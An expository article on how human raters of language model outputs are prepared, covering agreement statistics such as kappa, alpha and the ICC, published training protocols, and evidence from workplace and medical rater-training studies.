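# Training and practice for human raters of language model outputs, and its effect on agreement and scores

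## What does it mean to prepare a rater, and what could preparation change?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a request. People who build or study these models can assess that text by asking *raters*, people who score, compare or label it. Some raters are specialists in the subject. Others are *crowd workers*, who do short paid tasks through an online platform and usually have no special expertise. Before scoring starts, researchers often prepare raters with instructions, examples, trial ratings or a meeting. They hope this will make the scores more consistent and perhaps more correct, but a study can find one improvement without the other.

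### Why people score model outputs

Software can also score text, for instance by counting how many word sequences an output shares with a reference text. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) argued that such scores are hard to interpret, since a correct but unexpected wording can get a low score. They also noted that many studies had found that these metrics do not track people's judgements. They concluded that human evaluation remained the gold standard for assessing a system's overall quality.

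Language models have since become judges too. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, points out that model judges now equal or exceed human raters in reliability on several aspects of text quality, so researchers can no longer treat human ratings as an unquestioned standard. But they still use human ratings to check the model judges. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, compared its model judge's labels with those that experts had settled on for 300 conversations. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters labelled every chatbot turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. The model judge matched the raters' most common label far more often when the raters agreed with one another. Inconsistent human ratings therefore make it hard to tell how good a model judge is.

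Raters do four main kinds of task. The most familiar is rating on a scale, where a *rubric* sets out the written criteria and defines each level. In the 2018 conference papers that van der Lee and colleagues surveyed, the five-point scale was the most common format, followed by a choice between two outputs. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), crowd workers compared two interfaces generated by different methods for the same request, and picked a winner or declared a tie. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

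Raters may also mark errors, either by highlighting the faulty passage or by assigning the whole output to an error class. Raters in *When Meanings Meet* (2026) assigned error classes using a decision tree. Finally, raters may judge whether a person or a machine produced something. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), 36 graduate students rated spoken replies on a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, without being told who or what had spoken. Results from this kind of task are hard to apply to the others because the researchers know the true source of every reply, whereas ratings of helpfulness or style have no such fact to be checked against.

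### What counts as preparation

An *introduction* explains the task and the rubric, in a written guideline, a video or a live session. A *worked example* is an output that raters see with its correct or agreed score and the reason for that score. A *practice round* is a set of trial ratings that researchers leave out of the results. *Feedback* means telling a rater, after a judgement, what the correct or agreed answer was.

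Practice often comes with feedback, but it doesn't have to. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend a practice trial that includes both very good and very bad outputs, so that raters can get used to the scale before the real task. Such a trial can show raters how much quality varies even if nobody tells them which scores were right.

In a *calibration session*, raters score the same items separately and then discuss their disagreements before the main scoring. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, describes a simple version. Two raters score the same 10 responses on scales from 0 to 3. They then compare scores, discuss every gap of two points or more, and agree on how to interpret the parts of the rubric that repeatedly cause problems. The session is also a chance to correct a rater who consistently scores too low on a criterion, and raters are not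 graded on it.

Projects tend to combine these elements. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, raters read definitions of 11 risk categories and 48 sub-risks, then studied three worked examples for each category: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. They labelled 15 or 30 practice items on their own and discussed their disagreements as a group. Only those who matched at least 80% of the reference labels went on to the main task. The paper calls this sequence calibration, a word that other authors use only for the discussion. If the raters who pass then agree well, it is unclear which of the steps produced that agreement.

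### Selection, rubric changes and checks during the work

The last step in *SafeTutors* is a *qualification test*. Unlike the other steps, it determines who may rate, so it can improve the ratings without anyone learning anything. Suppose half the candidates label 90% of items correctly and the other half 60%. Hiring only the first half raises average accuracy from 75% to 90%. Candidates can also learn from a test. For *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model outputs sound in 47 languages, expert raters took practice tests with a pass mark of 80%, and those who fell short repeated the training. Selection and preparation are hard to separate in a design like that.

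Rewriting the rubric is different from preparing the raters, although both often start from the same meeting. The *ShiJianBench* team had two raters label a pilot set, used their disagreements to improve the guideline, and repeated the cycle until agreement was stable. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five recorded sessions and then discussed their disagreements with a moderator. They agreed on how to read the rubric but left its scale descriptions unchanged, and the team recorded the agreed readings only in informal notes. Any later rater can use the improved *ShiJianBench* guideline, but most of what the three raters in the audio study worked out is known only to them, so new raters given the same rubric can't be expected to reach the same agreement.

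Researchers may also check quality while raters are working. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which tested how well models comment on fiction, had its raters complete a tutorial and then pass a quiz on three stories that experts had labelled. After every batch, the team checked each rater's agreement with the others and the time spent per story. It threw out the work of raters who failed these checks and had other people redo about 360 responses. The tutorial is preparation, the quiz is mainly selection, and the batch checks are quality control. All three can raise the agreement that a paper reports.

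### Four things that preparation could change

Preparing raters could affect four things. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often different raters give the same item the same score. *Accuracy* is how closely ratings match a known answer or an expert reference score. *Severity* is a rater's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than others. *Ranking* is the order of the models once researchers have added up their scores.

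Most of the literature concerns agreement. *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018) cites Bayerl and Paul's meta-analysis of 96 annotation studies, which listed seven factors that affect agreement. Two of them were whether raters received training and how intensive it was. That is a reason to take training seriously, but a comparison across studies is weak evidence that training itself caused the differences in agreement, because a team that trains its raters thoroughly may also write a clearer rubric or hire more carefully.

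Raters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. If every rater is told that the longer response is always better, they will agree almost perfectly, but their ratings will measure only length. James distinguishes reliability (consistent use of a scheme) from validity (measuring the intended thing), and warns that biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) measured both agreement and accuracy by comparing every pair of its seven raters with each other and each rater with the labels of three experts. Comparison with experts measures accuracy only to the extent that the experts are right.

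An invented example shows how the four effects are related. Rater A scores four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B scores the same responses 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their exact agreement is 0%, but they rank the responses identically, because B is one point more lenient on each. If training lowers each of B's scores by one, exact agreement rises to 100%, the overall mean falls from 3.0 to 2.5, and the order of the responses stays the same.

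Agreement rises from 0% to 100%, but the example doesn't show whether accuracy improved. If an expert panel would have given 1, 2, 3 and 4, training corrected B's scores. If the panel would have given 2, 3, 4 and 5, training made B wrong about every response, when B had been right about all of them before.

Whether the fall in the mean matters depends on how the scores are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology study, gives the example of a researcher choosing photographs by their ratings. Steady differences between raters matter little if the researcher wants the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but they do matter if the researcher wants all faces above a fixed score. Similarly, the four responses had average scores of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 before the training and 1, 2, 3 and 4 afterwards. Their order stayed the same, but with a pass mark of 3.5, two responses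 pass before the training and one passes after.

The order stayed the same because both raters scored everything. If A scored only one model's outputs and B only another's, and the models were equally good, B's model would score a full point higher just because B is more lenient. Training that makes the raters equally lenient would remove this false lead. More generally, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark show in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that the less overlap there is between the raters of different items, the more the raters' severity distorts comparisons between the items. When a rater chooses between two outputs, a steady leniency largely cancels out because the same person judges both.

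Training can also change a ranking by teaching raters to notice something they used to miss. If raters learn to spot invented facts, the model whose outputs contain more of them will drop in the ranking. This happens because the raters are now measuring something different, and a uniform shift in severity would not have the same effect.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, and van der Lee and colleagues advise reporting it alongside any more complex statistic. But raters sometimes agree by chance, and when one label is very common they do so nearly all the time. Artstein gives an extreme example from the annotation of scientific text, where only about 200 of 19,000 words belonged to the category the raters were looking for. Two raters who each picked 200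 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

*Chance-corrected agreement* is agreement beyond what guessing would produce. For two raters and a set of categories the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater used each label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

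In a second invented example, two raters each pass 90 of 100 responses. They both pass 82, both fail 2, and disagree on the other 16, so observed agreement is 84%. The probability that both pass a response at random is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that both fail it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement, Pₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. It is low because the observed agreement of 84% is only slightly higher than the 82% expected from two raters who each pass 90% of responses at random.

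Kappa depends on how common each label is. If each rater passed 50 responses, with 42 passed by both and 42 failed by both, observed agreement would again be 84%, but Pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.68. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) discuss this dependence in *The Kappa Statistic*, and it complicates any comparison of kappa before and after training. Training that makes raters fail more responses can raise kappa even when they disagree as often as before.

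This problem arose in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), in which two raters labelled 120 recorded episodes of AI agents at work. On one yes-or-no question they agreed 74.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.306 because each rater answered "yes" in at least 69% of cases. The researchers had expected such a problem and planned from the start to also report Gwet's AC1, whose chance term is less sensitive to lopsided labels. It was 0.595. For the invented raters who pass 90 responses each, AC1 is about 0.80 and kappa is 0.11. Any one of these numbers alone gives a poor idea of how the raters behaved.

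Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Amidei and colleagues quote a conventional rule for interpreting agreement, under which values of 0.8 and above are good and values below 0.67 are grounds for discarding the data. They add that agreement in human evaluations of automatically generated questions was usually below 0.6, and they doubt that such cut-offs suit judgements of language.

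### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In Krippendorff's alpha, Dₒ is the disagreement observed within items, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if scores were assigned by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows how to apply alpha to any number of raters, to incomplete data, and to categories, ranks or numbers. Each type of data needs its own definition of distance. For categories, the distance depends only on whether two labels match. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

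Before their training, raters A and B differ by one point on every response, so Dₒ is 1. The average squared difference between any two of the eight scores, across all responses, is about 3.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71. Treating the same scores as unordered categories would give an alpha of −0.12. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted coefficients like alpha suit many annotation tasks better than kappa does, but concede that their values are harder to interpret.

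The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of variation in numerical scores that comes from the items rather than from the raters or from noise. Ten Hove and colleagues split the variance of the scores into three parts: σ²ᵢ for real differences between items, σ²ᵣ for differences in severity between raters, and σ²ₑ for everything else. Two versions follow for the score of a single rater:

ICC for consistency = σ²ᵢ / (σ²ᵢ + σ²ₑ)

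ICC for absolute agreement = σ²ᵢ / (σ²ᵢ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)

The consistency version leaves out severity, which is appropriate for a ranking when every rater scores every item. The absolute version counts severity as error, which is appropriate when the score itself matters. For A and B, the item variance is 1.67, the rater variance is 0.5 and the residual variance is zero, so consistency is 1.0 and absolute agreement is 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency value above the absolute one is a sign of systematic differences between raters.

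| Raters A and B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 1.0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, numerical scores | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overall mean score | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The training produced all the possible improvement on one measure but none on the other, on which the raters were already perfectly consistent. A study of rater training therefore has to report which measure it used and, for the ICC, which form. Koo and Li (2016) list ten forms in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. Some describe the score of one rater and others the average of several, which is always steadier when there is any error to average out. For A and B before training, the absolute ICC is 0.77 for a single rater and 0.87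 for the average of the two. Comparing the first figure with the second would show an improvement even though neither rater had changed a score.

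## What are raters actually given before they score?

Published protocols range from one page of instructions to several weeks of practice and meetings. Researchers can give a page of instructions to hundreds of crowd workers at almost no cost. Weeks of training take so much of everyone's time that they suit only a few raters who will stay with the project that long.

### Instructions and a short test

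At minimum, raters get an explanation on the opening page of the rating tool. Shimorina and Belz (2021) count even this as preparation in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, a form on which researchers record how they ran an experiment with human raters. An opening page is easy to show to every new rater, but researchers can't tell who has read or understood it, so many crowdsourcing projects add a test.

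*UniSumEval* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, had raters check the facts in each summary and judge how complete and concise it was. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of model judges, had raters pick the better of two chatbot responses. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) had raters mark the errors in generated text. All three recruited raters on online platforms and accepted only those with a good record there.

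| | *UniSumEval* | *Trust or Escalate* | *LLMs as Span Annotators* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific | Prolific |
| Approval rate on earlier work | Above 95% | At least 99% | Above 99% |
| Other requirements | At least 1,000 accepted tasks | Fluent English and a bachelor's degree | English as first language and over 100 submissions |
| Test | 10 comprehension questions modelled on the task | 10 examples based on the guidelines | Tutorial, then a trial task |
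| Pay | 50% above the average US minimum wage, plus bonuses | $15 an hour | £9.58 an hour for the test, £10.70 for the main task |

To qualify as raters for *Trust or Escalate*, people had to score more than 80% on ten examples, which means at least nine right answers if every example counts equally. The researchers wanted raters who understood the guidelines and followed them carefully, and 21 people qualified.

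In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, the tutorial contained guidelines and examples of individual errors. To pass the test, a worker needed an F1 score above 0.5, where F1 measures from 0 to 1 how well two sets of markings overlap. That was higher than the average of 0.444 that seven in-house annotators had reached with one another on 12 shared examples. Of the 230 people who took the test, 50 qualified and 45 of those accepted the main task. The team paid everyone who took the test.

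In *Help Me Write a Story*, a Google DeepMind study, 64 fluent English speakers completed a tutorial and quiz before rating a model's advice on short stories. The researchers had found that people needed training specifically for this task. Raters read detailed instructions with examples, which they could consult again while working. In the main task, they read a story and wrote their own advice to its author before seeing the model's, which encouraged them to read the story carefully. They then answered up to seven multiple-choice questions about the model's advice. The median time per item was 82 seconds and the average rater did 90 items, or roughly two hours of work.

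Agreement in *Help Me Write a Story* varied widely from question to question. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.95 for whether the model had called the story perfect or suggested changes, 0.40 for whether its suggestions were correct, and 0.15 for whether the rater agreed with the model that a story was perfect. All of the raters had taken the same tutorial, so the differences must come mainly from the questions. A reader therefore can't learn much about the training from an agreement figure without also knowing what the raters had to decide.

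### Repeated practice with individual comments

Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, designed a procedure that shows who is good at a task and also tells the others what they got wrong. Their crowd workers read a sentence, wrote questions about the role each person or thing played in a verb's action, and highlighted the answers, rather than scoring model outputs. Linguists usually leave this kind of analysis to trained annotators.

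The researchers opened a trial round to anyone on the platform and contacted the workers who did reasonably well. These workers read short guidelines on the subtler points of the task and completed two practice rounds of 15 verbs each. After each round, they received detailed comments by email on their errors and missed answers. Software found the mistakes by comparing their work with an expert's, which kept the trainer's effort to about half an hour per worker. The workers spent about two hours on training and received full pay for it. The researchers trained 30 workers and kept 11.

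If all 30 workers finished, training took about 60 hours of paid work and 15 hours of the trainer's time. That comes to about five and a half paid hours, and nearly an hour and a half of the trainer's time, for each worker who stayed. This looks like a modest amount of time per worker for a large dataset, but a lot for a study that needs only a few dozen ratings.

Roit and colleagues compared their data with an earlier dataset made by untrained crowd workers. Their data contained 25% more roles, with no loss of precision and at a similar cost per verb. But they also had two workers annotate each verb separately and a third merge the results, whereas in the earlier project one worker wrote the questions and others only checked them. The comparison supports the whole procedure, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from training.

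*Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (Slobodkin, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) adapted the procedure for workers who highlighted the passages in hotel and business reviews that supported a summary. Workers began with three open rounds on a simplified tool, each with one summary sentence and one short review. The researchers commented on every attempt and checked in the next round whether the worker had followed the comments. Those who had then watched a 25-minute tutorial and completed three more rounds with full-length texts, the full guidelines and the real tool. Each round took up to five minutes, so the whole preparation lasted less than an hour. The eight workers who completed it annotated all 1,000 items in the dataset.

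A test with a pass mark, like the one in *Trust or Escalate*, picks people who are already good at the task. Slobodkin and colleagues also picked people who responded to correction, so someone who started badly could still be chosen.

In the same project, the raters of model outputs had much less preparation. Three of the researchers tried the scales on 10 outputs, then scored 100 others from 1 to 7 on how faithful each was to the highlighted passages and how fully it covered them. Their average kappa was 0.49 for faithfulness and 0.42 for coverage. Researchers already know what they mean by a criterion, which may be why they felt little need for training. But if even they agree only moderately, outside raters with the same short trial may well do worse.

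### A week of onboarding

In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), six raters spent a full working week preparing to assess meeting summaries. A model had written each summary for a particular reader, and the raters judged, among other things, whether it was factual and suited what the reader already knew. The raters were students of computer science, psychology or communication, and they had employment contracts with the university rather than being paid per item.

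Each rater received a handbook in English and in their native language. Every criterion came with a definition and two examples, one of a problem that hardly affected the summary's quality and one of a problem that affected it badly. Raters could therefore see roughly where the two ends of the scale lay. The week then ran as follows:

1. The researchers introduced the project at a meeting and went through each definition.
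2. Raters assessed five practice summaries and discussed anything unclear in individual meetings.
3. They assessed five more, and a group meeting dealt with remaining differences in how they understood the task.
4. The researchers met each rater again to review their work.

The researchers set no numerical pass mark. They read the reasons that raters gave for their scores, judged that all six raters understood the task, and kept them all. Reading the reasons can uncover misunderstandings that can't be seen from the scores alone, for example when a rater gives the right score because of a problem that belongs under another criterion. But it leaves more to the researchers' discretion than a fixed threshold does.

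Supervision continued during the three weeks of rating. The team held regular meetings, checked for missing or confused explanations, and returned inadequate work to the rater. It also calculated agreement halfway through so it could call a meeting if the raters had begun to disagree more. Raters spent an average of 25 minutes on each summary. Their final alpha ranged from 0.68 for whether a summary suited the reader's knowledge to 0.84 for factuality. Kirstein and colleagues give no figure from before the onboarding, and the later supervision may also have raised agreement, so the first week's effect is unknown.

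In smaller projects, a new rater sometimes trains with someone who already knows the scheme. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), a third rater joined two others to classify comments on students' texts. The new rater studied the guidelines, labelled 60 comments from earlier pilot rounds, and discussed disagreements with one of the original raters until they reached consensus. The team then measured agreement on 40 new comments and got a kappa of 0.68. After that, all three raters labelled the 100 comments for the study. The new rater had labelled as many comments in preparation as in the real task, which few projects with paid crowd workers could afford.

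### How OpenAI prepared its raters in 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) remains one of the more detailed accounts of how an AI company, OpenAI, prepared its raters. The researchers paid people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which summary people will prefer, and then used that model to train the system that wrote the summaries. The system therefore learned to write the kind of summary the raters preferred.

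In an earlier project of this kind, a model learned to write summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor. The two groups had different ideas of quality, so the new team decided to train every rater to agree with the researchers and to keep checking that they did.

The researchers started by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, beginning with whether it captures the essence of the post, but give no firm rule for weighing one quality against another. Raters were supposed to learn this through practice and feedback, so another team couldn't reproduce the full standard from the printed instructions alone.

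New raters came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. In paid training, they all worked on the same summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who reached a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with them.

In the main task, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then recorded their preference on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. Usually only one rater judged each pair, but 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The team could use these to measure agreement and show raters where they had disagreed with others.

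Raters could also ask questions in a chat room or during office hours, and researchers occasionally discussed disagreements with them on video calls. The team kept good raters for the whole project and fired the weakest. To check whether standards shifted over time, it included comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The share of raters who preferred the model's summary stayed about the same.

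In a separate task, raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 and received more worked examples beforehand. The instructions described scores of 1, 4 and 7 for each quality and showed several summaries with the researchers' own scores and explanations. A small group tried the task first, and the researchers added answers to the group's common questions to the instructions for everyone else.

Stiennon and colleagues reported how often people chose the same summary, leaving out cases where somebody had no preference:

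| Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Raters with researchers, on summaries from one model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with one another, on summaries from the same model | 73% ± 4 |
| Raters with researchers, estimate for all the reward model's training data | 73% ± 3 |
| Raters with one another, in the same training data | 72% |
| Researchers with one another, hardest comparisons | About 65% |
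| Researchers with one another, easiest comparisons | About 80% |
| Researchers with one another, comparisons they had discussed | About 95% |

The raters agreed with the researchers about as often (77%) as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. If both summaries in a pair are equally likely to win, 77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.54 and 73% to 0.46.

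These percentages describe raters who had completed the training and passed the threshold. OpenAI published no figures for the same people before training or for an untrained group, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The figures also measure agreement with a particular group of researchers. That target makes sense for a company that wants its model to follow its own idea of a good summary, but other readers might prefer different summaries.

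More agreement didn't always make the data more useful either. Taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one judgement per pair so it could cover as many pairs as possible. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

The 2020 account is detailed but does not give the number of practice comparisons, the pass thresholds or the number of people who failed. *Help Me Write a Story*, Google DeepMind's 2025 study of story feedback, includes more of the written material, with the questions and instructions reproduced word for word. It also gives the length of the quiz but not the pass mark, so another laboratory could reuse the instructions without knowing what score raters needed.

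### How often papers report preparation

In question 3.2.4 of their form, Shimorina and Belz ask researchers to describe, in their own words, any training or practice that raters had before scoring began, including practice ratings and introductory explanations. Separate questions cover how the researchers recruited raters and which characteristics raters had to have. Careful answers to all three would let a reader distinguish what raters were taught from what they were selected for. But the form sets no minimum level of detail, so a team could answer 3.2.4 with a single sentence about an instruction page or with a full timetable.

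Most papers describe their preparation in far less detail. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Only 22% mentioned any procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings. This category includes training, but also pilot studies, repeated checks and keeping only items on which every rater agreed, so at most 22% of the papers described training.

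| Information in the paper | Share of 284 papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Task introduction or guidelines | About 50% |
| Inter-rater agreement | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |

In the table, 46% of papers report agreement but only 22% report a quality procedure, so at least 24% of all papers give an agreement figure without describing any such procedure. The true share is higher if some papers describe a procedure but report no agreement.

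Mei and colleagues counted generously, giving credit for any information, however incomplete. But their count may still make practice look worse than it is, because they conclude that researchers rarely use quality control from data showing only that researchers rarely mention it. A team may have trained its raters for days and left this out to save space.

Reading the papers was itself a difficult rating task, so two lead researchers spent three weeks training the three students who read papers with them. After an introductory meeting, the students answered the 37 questions for each of 10 papers on their own, then went through their answers individually with the leads, who also clarified some of the definitions. On five more papers, the students matched the leads' agreed answers to the yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The reporting rates in the table are therefore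 approximate, although an error of a few percentage points would hardly change the overall pattern.

Mei and colleagues also offer a sample paragraph to show that a team can report the essentials briefly. It describes the three weeks only as "a multi-week calibration process" and omits the number of practice papers and the individual feedback. Its figures for agreement on the yes-or-no questions, 73% with a kappa of 0.54, don't match those in the methods section. A team that followed this sample would report more than most current papers do, but not enough for readers to repeat the training.

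### What the word "trained" leaves out

In the study of comments on student writing, kappa was 0.68 between a newcomer and an experienced rater on 40 comments outside the practice set. If the raters had instead calculated kappa on the 60 comments they had just discussed, a high value might only have shown that they remembered the discussion, not that they could apply the guidelines to new comments. When a paper says only that its raters "were trained" and gives their kappa, the reader can't tell which kind of agreement was measured.

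The reader also would not know how many people had dropped out. Roit and colleagues kept 11 of 30 trained workers, while Kirstein and colleagues kept all six of their raters. Another team could copy Roit and colleagues' training exactly but keep everyone, and get much lower agreement without having made a mistake in the training. The number of people who started is as important as the number who finished, and takes only a few words to report.

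The source of the correct answers also matters. OpenAI's raters learned the researchers' preferences, and the workers who wrote questions about verbs learned from expert annotations. In both cases the researchers had settled the answers before practice began. In the meeting-summary project, however, the team dropped one criterion and merged two others after discussions with the raters, before the final round of rating. Dropping a troublesome criterion can improve agreement even if the raters get no better at applying the ones that remain.

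Even a long description of the rating procedure can be unclear. In the main text, Kirstein and colleagues say that all six raters scored each of the 48 summaries in the final round. In the appendix, they say that four raters scored each summary and that each rater handled about eight. But four ratings for each of 48 summaries, split among six raters, would be 32 per rater, so a reader can't be sure how many judgements the agreement figures are based on.

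## What has rater training achieved in workplaces, medicine and language tests?

The teams that trained raters for the language model projects above did not compare them with a randomly chosen untrained group, so their results can't show how much difference the training made. Researchers have made that comparison in three older fields, where managers score employees, doctors score medical students, and examiners score essays and speech in a foreign language. Like raters of model outputs, they all score a performance against a rubric. Training has clearly helped in workplace experiments. In medicine, most trials have found no significant effect, and in language testing the results depend on what the researchers measured.

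### Warning raters about errors or teaching them a standard

Woehr and Huffcutt sorted rater training into four kinds in their 1994 review *Rater training for performance appraisal*, and researchers still use their terms. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, describe them as follows:

- *Rater error training* warns raters about common mistakes. These include leniency, central tendency (staying near the middle of the scale) and halo (letting a good overall impression raise every separate score).
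- *Behavioural observation training* teaches raters to watch for particular actions and record them, rather than form a general impression.
- *Performance dimension training* explains each criterion before the raters start.
- *Frame-of-reference training* also teaches them what level of performance deserves each score, often through practice and feedback.

Early workplace studies found that error training reduced the errors it targeted but had almost no effect on accuracy. For example, a chatbot answer that is accurate, clear and polite deserves high scores for all three qualities, so a rater who lowers one score to avoid a halo effect makes the ratings less accurate. In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative to error training.

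Experimenters at three American universities used a version that lasts 45 minutes. Groups of three to ten students learned to score executives on analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity. The executives were taking part in a role play, in which a sales manager meets a subordinate. The training had five steps:

1. The trainer handed out the scales and read the definitions and score descriptions aloud.
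2. The trainer discussed behaviour that would earn a high or low score on each quality.
3. The students watched a practice video and scored it. The executive in it did well on some qualities and badly on others.
4. The group compared its scores on a whiteboard and discussed them.
5. The trainer revealed the target score for each quality and explained the reasons for it.

The mixed performance in the practice video is useful because a student who gives everything the same score will miss several targets.

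In theory, raters start with their own ideas of, say, good leadership, and the training's definitions, examples and target scores are supposed to replace these with a shared one. Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, predicted that a shared standard would help people both remember and score what they had seen. In that experiment, with 174 participants, trained raters scored more accurately. Later research supports the theory more directly. Trained raters' ideas of good performance were closer to those of experts, and this closeness helped predict their accuracy even after the researchers controlled for their factual knowledge.

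But raters don't always accept the standard they are taught. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 16 medical examiners who had compared their scores with an expert panel's. Some adjusted to the panel, while others dismissed its score, particularly if they found its reasons unconvincing. Examiners who knew the panel's score before watching the performance also engaged less.

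### Workplace experiments

Woehr and Huffcutt's review pooled 29 comparative studies. As Vergis and colleagues summarise it, all four kinds of training had moderate benefits, and frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The benefit varied little with who the raters were, what the training was for or which materials the trainers used.

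The size of the gain depended on how researchers defined accuracy. Training most improved behavioural accuracy, which is how correctly raters report what a person did, and Borman's differential accuracy, which is high when a rater's scores on a criterion rise and fall with the experts' scores from one person to the next. Better differential accuracy is especially useful for comparing language models, because it means raters are better at telling stronger performances from weaker ones.

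In these experiments, accuracy usually means closeness to scores set by experts. Only the trained raters have had the experts' standard explained to them, so part of their gain over the control group may come simply from learning what the experts want. Critics also point out that experts often disagree with each other and that researchers derive the "true" score in different ways.

A pooled analysis of four experiments with the 45-minute protocol compared the scores of 302 students randomly assigned to frame-of-reference training with those of 169 assigned to a control session of the same length. In the control session, the trainer read out the definitions and showed a general film about assessing performance. Depending on the university, 60% to 77% of the students had never rated anyone's performance before. After the session, all the students scored two videos of about 15 minutes each,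 one of an executive whom experts had rated below average and one of an executive rated above average.

The researchers then split the variation in the scores by source, as in the calculation of an intraclass correlation:

| Source of variation in the scores | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the strong and the weak executive | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters disagreeing on how far apart the two executives were | 13.0% | 22.8% |
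| Unexplained variation, including noise | 25.9% | 39.3% |
| Differences between the qualities rated | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| University where the session took place | 0.3% | 1.4% |

In the control group, disagreement about the gap and unexplained variation together made up 62% of the total variation, almost twice the share due to the difference between the executives. In the trained group they made up 39%, less than the share due to that difference. The university had little effect, although each had its own trainers and students.

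Almost all of the improvement was in ratings of the weak executive. Both groups scored the strong executive similarly, but the trained group scored the weak one lower than the control group did on five of six ratings (the five qualities and an overall score). If training had the same effect on ratings of model outputs, it would lower the scores of poor responses but not those of good ones, which would widen the gap between models.

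With only two videos, though, the result could depend on these executives' particular traits, such as their age or manner. The control group also had no practice video, so the trained students may have done better partly because they had already scored a similar meeting. Experiments that isolate practice and feedback can test this better.

### Doctors as examiners

Medical schools often assess students in staged clinical exams, where a doctor scores them as they examine a patient or discuss treatment. The result can decide whether a student qualifies, so agreement between examiners matters. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies that compared doctors' ratings with and without training, or after different amounts of it. Four of the 14 reported a benefit. All four positive studies concerned skills such as interviewing patients. The four studies of technical skills, such as suturing, found no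 effect.

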